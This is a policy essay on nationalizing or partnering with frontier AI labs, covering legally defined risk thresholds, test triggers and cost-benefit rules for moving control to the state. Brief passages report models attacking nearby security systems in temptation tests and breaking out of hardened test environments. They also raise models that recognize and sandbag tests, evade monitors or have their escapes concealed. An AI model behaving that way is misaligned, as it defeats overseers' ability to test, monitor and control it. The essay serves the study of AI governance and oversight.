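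### Whether the researchers would stay

jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, describes what a takeover might do to the staff. The pseudonymous writer spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab and thinks these organizations have no reliable recipe for success. Researchers choose settings for a training run partly on instinct, some experiments work for reasons nobody can explain, and a handful of specialists can decide whether a lab leads or trails. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Many of the senior people are already rich enough to leave without worrying about money.

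In jhallard's scenario, the government forces Anthropic to remove a model's refusals, and the company obeys. Staff stop working late and start documenting their decisions to protect themselves, so the job takes twice as long. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month. Investors begin to worry about political risk, and the lab struggles to pay for computing capacity it has already ordered. The government guarantees its debts in exchange for board seats and classified work, which divides employees by security clearance. More employees leave, then customers do too, and the state is left controlling a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

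This story is invented, and nearly everything in it goes wrong. The wartime contractors worked under far stricter rules, and many of their scientists stayed because they believed in the goal. A Chinese breakthrough or a catastrophic cyberattack might persuade AI researchers to do the same. Still, the story shows what officials could and couldn't seize. Another lab could use confiscated chips fairly quickly, but it would have more trouble with methods, which may depend on a particular model's design. No order can transfer what a researcher knows but has never written down, and although Congress could conceivably draft researchers, it couldn't force them to think hard.

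The labs are trying to automate much of their research. jhallard concedes that a lab with 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, while one with 15 executives supervising automated research would resemble a defense contractor. A government that waited for this might gain control just by replacing the board. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that models were getting closer to improving themselves without human help, according to The Cairo Review, so labs could reach that point fairly soon. Automation would make a takeover more practical, but it would also weaken the staff's power to refuse a dangerous order.

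### Whether the government can hire its own

The state could avoid these problems by building its own lab instead of taking over the companies. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Sitaraman and Pascal call for publicly owned data centers, public data, and models developed by government employees, and for regulating the private AI industry like a public utility. They argue that decades of outsourcing have left agencies dependent on expensive contractors and unable to judge their work. Existing programs don't solve this dependence. The National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot that gives researchers computing time, relies on AI companies to donate much of it.

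Sitaraman and Pascal expect "mission-driven" public employees to cost less than contractors and to help the government buy more wisely from companies. They cite the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the internet and Operation Warp Speed against the charge that officials can't hire or build fast enough. If public AI would require the government to hire many technical people, they consider that an advantage, because the government needs them anyway.

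In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Glenn Lockwood, who builds AI infrastructure and used to work on government supercomputing, calls the idea of affordable AI experts absurd. To compete with industry, he writes, agencies would have to pay some researchers more than the president earns. Higher pay wouldn't be enough, because ambitious people also dislike slow decisions and colleagues whom managers can't dismiss. He also asks what would happen to a public data center when Congress fails to pass a budget. During one such lapse his own employer, a contractor, kept paying him, but a private company would lose a lot of money if its AI chips sat idle for weeks. He rejects the comparison with Apollo because the government led the way to the Moon when nobody could make money there, whereas companies already compete fiercely to build AI.

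Lockwood has the better argument about training frontier models, but he proves less about public ownership than he thinks. His preferred examples, the Energy Department's supercomputing centers, including Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, are government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratories. Their staff work for contractors, so they avoid federal pay scales and some of the problems caused by government shutdowns. His objections therefore count much more against a state agency than against a GOCO laboratory. They also don't rule out smaller government teams. The government researchers who tested Fable 5's repaired safeguards in June 2026 didn't need to be able to build the model.

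Events have also weakened one of Lockwood's replies to Sitaraman and Pascal. They feared that a contractor might withhold a critical service over a policy disagreement, and he asked when a major technology company had ever done so. Anthropic came close when it refused to drop its military restrictions, although it was willing to keep supplying everything else.

### China's restraint

China is a useful test because its government faces few of the legal obstacles that an American president would. Its tools include party channels inside companies, data rules, model registration, cybersecurity reviews and control over public computing capacity, according to the Cairo Review. Beijing has nevertheless left its leading labs private. A 2025 law reaffirmed the role of private business, and the state has pushed large state-owned companies to build computing capacity that private AI firms can use. American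 labs are clearly deeply involved in the military, but the Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese labs are.

This suggests that a lack of legal power isn't the main obstacle to a takeover. Beijing holds back partly because a takeover could drive away researchers, and perhaps also because it already gets what it wants without one. An American president with weaker tools for steering companies might see more reason to seize one.

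According to The Cairo Review, Beijing might reconsider if a lab became indispensable and still resisted guidance, if a model caused a serious security or political incident, or if war threatened over Taiwan. It might also act if American labs crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private firms. Even then, officials would probably begin with tighter licenses, direct instructions and mandatory access.

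### A partnership under the same three tests

A partnership needs little new law. Agencies can already sign contracts, and the Defense Production Act protects companies from antitrust suits when they cooperate under certain government-approved agreements. Congress made that protection permanent, so it would remain in force even if the Act's temporary provisions lapsed in December. In 2020 federal officials used such an agreement to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment during the pandemic. Larger commitments would still need money from Congress. The Act generally requires a separate law before the government spends more than $50 million on purchases and subsidies to fix a single industrial shortage, although the pending bill would remove that rule.

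The cost depends on what the state wants to buy. For $30.4 billion, it could buy less than 1% of OpenAI and Anthropic, or a very large amount of security work, testing and reserved computing capacity. If it bought the services, researchers would keep their employer, shares and colleagues. Some might still object. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage, and the company let it expire. The government lost one supplier for one project. It would lose far more if the same people walked out of a lab it had just bought for $1 trillion.

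These advantages shrink as a partnership approaches full control. Belfield's final stage would give one body first claim on new chips, and if the sellers objected, Washington would have to rely on the largely untested allocation power. That stage's security rules would exclude some foreign researchers, as a takeover would. A looser partnership avoids both problems but needs the company's consent. If a lab refuses, the government can buy from a competitor, provided one has a good enough model.

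## How a risk threshold could move control to the state

Congress could postpone the choice between a partnership and a takeover by leaving the companies in charge and specifying what would change that. A risk threshold is a level of capability or danger, fixed in advance, that triggers stricter measures when a model reaches it. Here, the measure would be to transfer decision rights over the model from the company to the state. The leading labs have their own thresholds, but as of December 2026 no federal law gives the government a decision right when a model crosses one.

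A threshold set in law could have prevented some of the improvisation over Fable 5, because officials and Anthropic would have known the terms beforehand. It would also leave a president less room to use emergency powers against a critic. But lawmakers would have to describe a danger before seeing it.

### From a test result to a transfer of rights

Suppose Congress is worried about hacking. It has to settle six things:

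1. What to measure. One option is whether a model can break into a well-defended test network without human help. Testers should switch the safeguards off, since a thief who stole the weights could strip them out.
2. Who measures it. The company knows the model best but has the most to lose from a bad result. Government testers at CAISI, or a licensed outside group, could repeat the company's tests.
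3. Who declares the threshold crossed. A company might delay the announcement, and a president might make it for political reasons. A small technical board that has to publish its finding within days would be harder to pressure.
4. Which rights move. A finding about hacking could give the state control over release and the power to switch the model off. The company could keep its shares, its weights and its other training runs.
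5. What the company may contest. It should be able to dispute the test result, the state's view of its safeguards and the breadth of the order.
6. How control returns. The law needs a condition for handing the rights back, and a date on which they go back anyway.

The rights transferred to the state should depend on the type of danger. Control over a model's release helps prevent misuse by customers, but it doesn't protect against spies or against losing control of the model during training. A single threshold for "dangerous AI" would therefore give officials either too little power or far more than the problem requires.

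If a lawsuit could suspend the transfer, a company could keep selling a dangerous model for months while the courts considered the case. But a mistaken finding could ruin a company if officials never had to justify it. To limit both risks, a short hold could take effect at once, with a hearing before a specialized panel within two weeks. Anything longer would require stronger evidence. The company would also have to see the test to challenge its result. Under the June 2026 executive order, the government would test models in classified conditions, so the company's lawyers and engineers would need clearances.

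A law that returned control to the company only when the model fell below the risk threshold would never return it, because a model that can break into networks doesn't become less capable while the state holds it. It would be better to return control when the company's repaired safeguards pass the tests, or when freely downloadable models can do the same things and controlling this one no longer helps. After the Manhattan Project, Congress had to pass new laws in 1946 and 1954 before civilians and then private companies got a larger role. An AI law could instead end state control automatically unless officials renew it with fresh evidence.

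### The Cairo Review's ladder and its four triggers

In The Cairo Review's forecast, the United States could reach this point without a planned threshold. Officials could first demand information, then set conditions, and then integrate the labs' operations into defense work. They would seriously consider outright nationalization only if these steps disappointed them or a crisis occurred.

Any of four events could push Washington to operational integration or beyond:

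- A model crosses a widely recognized threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning. The pressure is greater if the lab itself says that general release is unsafe.
- The government loses visibility, for example by learning too late about a major training run or a jump in capability.
- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models and demand assured access, with the right to override the company.
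- A geopolitical shock occurs, such as a Chinese breakthrough or the discovery of a large overseas source of computing power that evades American controls.

This is a forecast of what would prompt officials to act, and it doesn't imply that each event should transfer control to the state. Military dependence is a poor legal trigger because it results from the government's own purchases. A company that knew it could lose control of its model by becoming too useful to the Pentagon would have a good reason not to sell to it. The government can protect itself better by requiring continuity of supply in the contract.

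Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence. The Cairo Review interprets this as an early sign of contingency planning rather than immediate policy, which seems right. The phrase mentions the most extreme outcome but doesn't specify what test would trigger it or how it could be reversed, so companies and officials have little to plan around.

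### Comparing the triggers

Lawmakers could also use computing power or a harmful incident as the trigger. The table compares five options.

| Trigger | When it acts | Main strength | Main weakness | What it could justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested capability | During or after training | Closest to the danger itself | Testers disagree, and companies can game tests | Control over release |
| Computing power used | Before or during training | Easy to count and predict | Misses models that efficient methods produce | Reports and tests |
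| Incident | After something goes wrong | Hard to dispute | Late, and discourages reporting | A temporary halt and supervised repair |
| Loss of visibility | When inspectors lose access | The company can fix it | Officials may not know what they are missing | A stop to training until access returns |
| Rival's breakthrough | When intelligence arrives | Brings money and political support | Secret evidence, unrelated to the company's conduct | Help with security and chips |

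Computing power used to be the natural measure for a threshold. President Biden's 2023 order set its main reporting requirement at 10²⁶ operations, and California's SB 53 uses the same number. A cluster of 100,000 chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 29 days to reach it. But Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, in many cases far fewer. They included models that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. A law that transferred control to the state at 10²⁶ operations would have missed some of the most capable models. Lowering the threshold would cover them, but also a growing number of harmless models. A computing threshold is therefore now better suited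 to deciding which developers to test than which to take over.

An incident is much stronger evidence than a forecast of danger, but the first serious incident may be the disaster the law was supposed to prevent. A company might also hide a model's escape from a test environment if reporting it would mean losing the model. Congress could reduce that temptation by reserving the harshest measures for companies that conceal incidents.

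A rival's breakthrough would probably create the most political pressure. In *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, the report of the forecasting workshop that Laye cited, five of the 11 participants thought the government would be more likely to compel an American lab to build a system if a military adversary had very advanced capabilities. But the rival's breakthrough would be no evidence of whether the American lab had been careless. If China had just caught up, taking over the best American lab and losing some of its researchers could be the wrong response.

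### OpenAI's Critical rating

The clearest working example of a capability threshold is in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company first published in December 2023, well before its models approached the dangers the framework covers. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

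On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it was pausing internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. It also added monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent and promised to test the model with government agencies and safety organizations.

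The firm conclusion came 25 days later, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark in which models exploit known flaws. The testers worried that some answers had leaked into its training data, so they built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. While working on these, Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. In tests led by human experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

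OpenAI measured the model, declared the threshold crossed and decided how to respond. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release, then judged its own new safeguards sufficient. On August 28, it restarted a large training run that it had paused earlier in the summer. The government gained no authority over any of these decisions.

Outside testers described Astra somewhat differently. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both of OpenAI's conditions depend on what counts as hardened. The findings may be compatible, since the testers used different targets, but a company about to lose control over a product would quote Irregular's sentence in court.

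The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published stronger evidence on December 1. It built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with a security-reviewed design and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI describes the results as a rapid advance in cyber capability since April.

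The test conditions favored the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the testers had switched off the cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Still, the fastest run took only 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. These results are good evidence of what someone could do with stolen weights, but weaker evidence about the version that customers use.

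AISI's test also shows how quickly a fixed test can become useless. The institute had expected Zero Energy to challenge models "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). Once every new model passes, the test can no longer distinguish a model that barely passes from one that is much more dangerous. Congress would do better to define the ability in law and let a technical agency update the tests.

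By the time AISI reported, the public was already using GPT-6.2 Astra. The US government had forced Fable 5 offline in June because of one way around its safeguards, but it issued no such order against Astra, which OpenAI itself had put at the highest risk level. Astra's safeguards may justify the difference. OpenAI says that in its tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra has further layers of protection behind those refusals. If so, capability alone should decide how closely the state examines a model, but the state should take control of release only if the safeguards also fail.

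### Limits tied to perplexity

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before exceeding a limit.

They suggested perplexity as a shared measure. It describes how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and better models have lower scores. If the model gives the correct tokens probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its loss is the average of −ln *p*, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options, and one that always gives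 it 50% has a perplexity of 2.

Perplexity has advantages as a trigger. Developers can measure it at the end of pretraining, before they turn the model into a product. It also keeps falling as models improve, whereas a pass-or-fail test like Zero Energy stops being informative. But perplexity depends on the text used to measure it, so a common limit would require every lab to use the same hidden sample and the same way of counting.

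Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, gives the details.

His first objection is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but on the measure of overall capability that Anthropic uses, GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

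Kaplan also thinks a lab could easily cheat by adjusting its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. If the limit covered only pretraining, labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

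These are strong objections to a single limit, and OpenAI had suggested using other measurements alongside loss. Kaplan would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly wants at least as much attention given to how much of the development work AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. A low perplexity could still be a useful early warning that testers should visit a lab.

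The bigger gap in Altman and Brockman's proposal is enforcement. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, was harsher in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), calling the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too dismissive, because a lab that publicly accepts a number could at least be embarrassed if it exceeded it. But the proposal covers only what to measure, and a transfer of control to the state would need the other five steps too.

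### When a shift is worth its cost

A simple rule can help decide where to put a threshold. The state should take control if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of a disaster if the company stays in charge, *r* is the share of that chance that state control would remove, *L* is the loss from the disaster, and *C* is the cost of the shift. The cost includes slower research and the risk that officials abuse their new power.

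Suppose *L* is $50 trillion, *r* is 0.2 and *C* is $0.5 trillion. State control would then prevent an expected loss of *p* × $10 trillion, which exceeds the cost when *p* is above 5%. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, so the calculation is useful mainly for showing which disagreements matter.

The case for state control depends as much on *r* as on *p*, though people who argue about thresholds usually focus on *p*. If the state would remove 40% of the danger, the break-even point falls to 2.5%. If it would remove 5%, the point rises to 20%, and at 1% the shift isn't worthwhile even if disaster is certain. The value of *r* may also be negative. A takeover could drive away the people who know how to keep the model safe, or lead China to speed up, and then a higher chance of disaster would weaken the case for state control. Even someone who thinks the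 possible loss is too great to put a price on has to believe that *r* is above zero to support a takeover on these grounds.

The rule can also mislead officials who compare a takeover only with doing nothing. Suppose that inspectors and a power to delay releases would cost $0.05 trillion and remove 15% of the danger. They would be worth having once *p* passed about 0.7%. Full control, at $0.5 trillion in total, would remove another 5% of the danger for an extra $0.45 trillion, which wouldn't be worthwhile until *p* reached 18%. With these numbers, a government that considered only the takeover would act too late and then do too much. This is a reason to give each stage of a partnership its own threshold.

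### Wrong takeovers

Even a good test produces many false alarms when dangerous models are rare. Suppose that companies build 20 frontier models, two of which are dangerous, and that a test detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On average, it flags 1.8 of the two dangerous models and 1.8 of the 18 safe ones. If the state took over every flagged model, half of the takeovers would be mistakes. At $0.5 trillion per takeover, those mistakes would cost $0.9 trillion.

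Although the test in this example seems excellent, a model it flags has only a 50% chance of being dangerous. If a dangerous model has, say, a 10% chance of causing the disaster, a flagged model has a 5% chance, which only just reaches the break-even point in the earlier calculation.

The government could run a second test on the flagged models. If that test were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would leave an average of 1.62 correct takeovers and 0.18 wrong ones, so nine in ten would be correct. But the government would miss an average of 0.38 dangerous models instead of 0.2. In practice the gain would be smaller, because two hacking tests may fail on the same models.

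The first alarm is therefore best used to trigger a limited step that is easy to undo, such as delaying a release for a few weeks while other testers examine the model. OpenAI did roughly this with Astra in August, when it tightened security because it couldn't rule out the Critical level. After further tests, the state could take over longer-lasting rights, but only for the dangers those tests confirmed. Even a short delay has a downside if the model would have helped defenders find flaws before attackers did.

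### Incentives to cheat

OpenAI's announcement about Astra was unusually candid, but the company decided what would happen next. If making the announcement had meant giving officials control of the release, OpenAI's managers would have had a reason to interpret "hardened" strictly or to wait for another round of tests. Under such a rule, some companies would stop running the tests. A law could require tests at fixed points in training and make hiding a result a crime, but it couldn't make a company search thoroughly for results that would trigger the transfer of control.

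A company can also train a model to do badly on a known test, or divide one system into parts that each stay under the limit. Testers can respond by keeping some tasks secret and by giving the model a little extra training to reveal hidden abilities. Testing is harder if the model can recognize a test and behave differently in it. One OpenAI experiment tempted models to attack nearby security systems instead of solving their assigned tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result probably reflects better training, but it would be the same if Astra had recognized the test.

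Officials can also abuse a risk threshold. One federal judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, and a vague threshold would make it easier to disguise such a punishment as a safety finding. A lab might lobby for a threshold that its rival's next model would cross first. Published definitions and a board that applies them to every developer would limit both problems, but the board would have to resist pressure from companies and the White House.

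### Acting too late

The workshop report estimates how likely the government would be to act in time. The workshop's participants, who met before the events of 2026, considered an AI system that makes leading researchers' work on algorithms ten times as fast. They assumed that somebody in the United States would build the first such system by the end of 2035. On average, they put the chance that a government-led project would build and acquire it at 34%, with an average range of 11% to 61%. The professional forecasters said 28% and the policy experts 40%.

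Of the 34%, 14 percentage points were for a consortium of several labs, 9 for a single willing contractor, 4 for a project that began and stayed in a government laboratory, 4 for nationalization partway through a project, and 3 for legal compulsion. The average combines conflicting views, which hardly changed after discussion.

*The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* counts a project as government-led only if the state decides when training starts and stops and also acquires the finished model. This excludes a law that makes a company hand over a copy of its model once it reaches a certain capability, which is one form a risk threshold could take. The 34% therefore doesn't cover every way the government could take control. Three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire a system after someone had built it and officials had seen how important it was. Two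 said the same of nationalization, because the government might not realize that a training run was on course to succeed.

Others pointed out that faster AI research might attract little attention in Washington compared with help in making a biological weapon. The Cairo Review adds that AI self-improvement will have no single moment like the first atomic test, and no clear definition of when it takes off. A threshold for this danger is especially important and easy to miss.

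Testing also takes time. The workshop's organizers described an ideal experiment in which some research teams work for ten weeks without modern AI, others work for one week with the new system, and judges then compare the results. If the system made research ten times as fast, a lab using it during those ten weeks could make about 100 weeks of progress at the old pace before the government learned that the system had crossed the threshold.

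Lawmakers can allow for delay by setting the trigger below the dangerous level. If a capability doubles every three months and the state needs six months to test, decide and take over, the trigger has to be a quarter of the dangerous level. A slower government needs a lower trigger, which will catch more harmless models.

### Models that nobody outside can see

A threshold that applies only at release would not cover the models a company uses internally. Anthropic's charts of its own progress, published with Kaplan's reply, include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model is well ahead of Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released. If such a model began to evade its monitors or speed up the design of its successor, it would be dangerous even if no customer ever used it.

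Anthropic published those charts by choice. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company also proposes reporting how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. It plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to include such evaluators, along with a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement.

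Access alone may not be enough to trigger a transfer of control. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators saw a great deal of internal material and could publish their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. An official who has to decide whether a threshold has been crossed should be able to see such details, even if commercial secrecy is a reasonable ground for keeping them from the public. The law would therefore have to let evaluators show the government everything they see.

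It could also make the loss of that access a separate trigger. If a lab shut its evaluators out of a frontier training run, it would have to stop the run until it restored their access. The lab would keep its weights, shares and staff.
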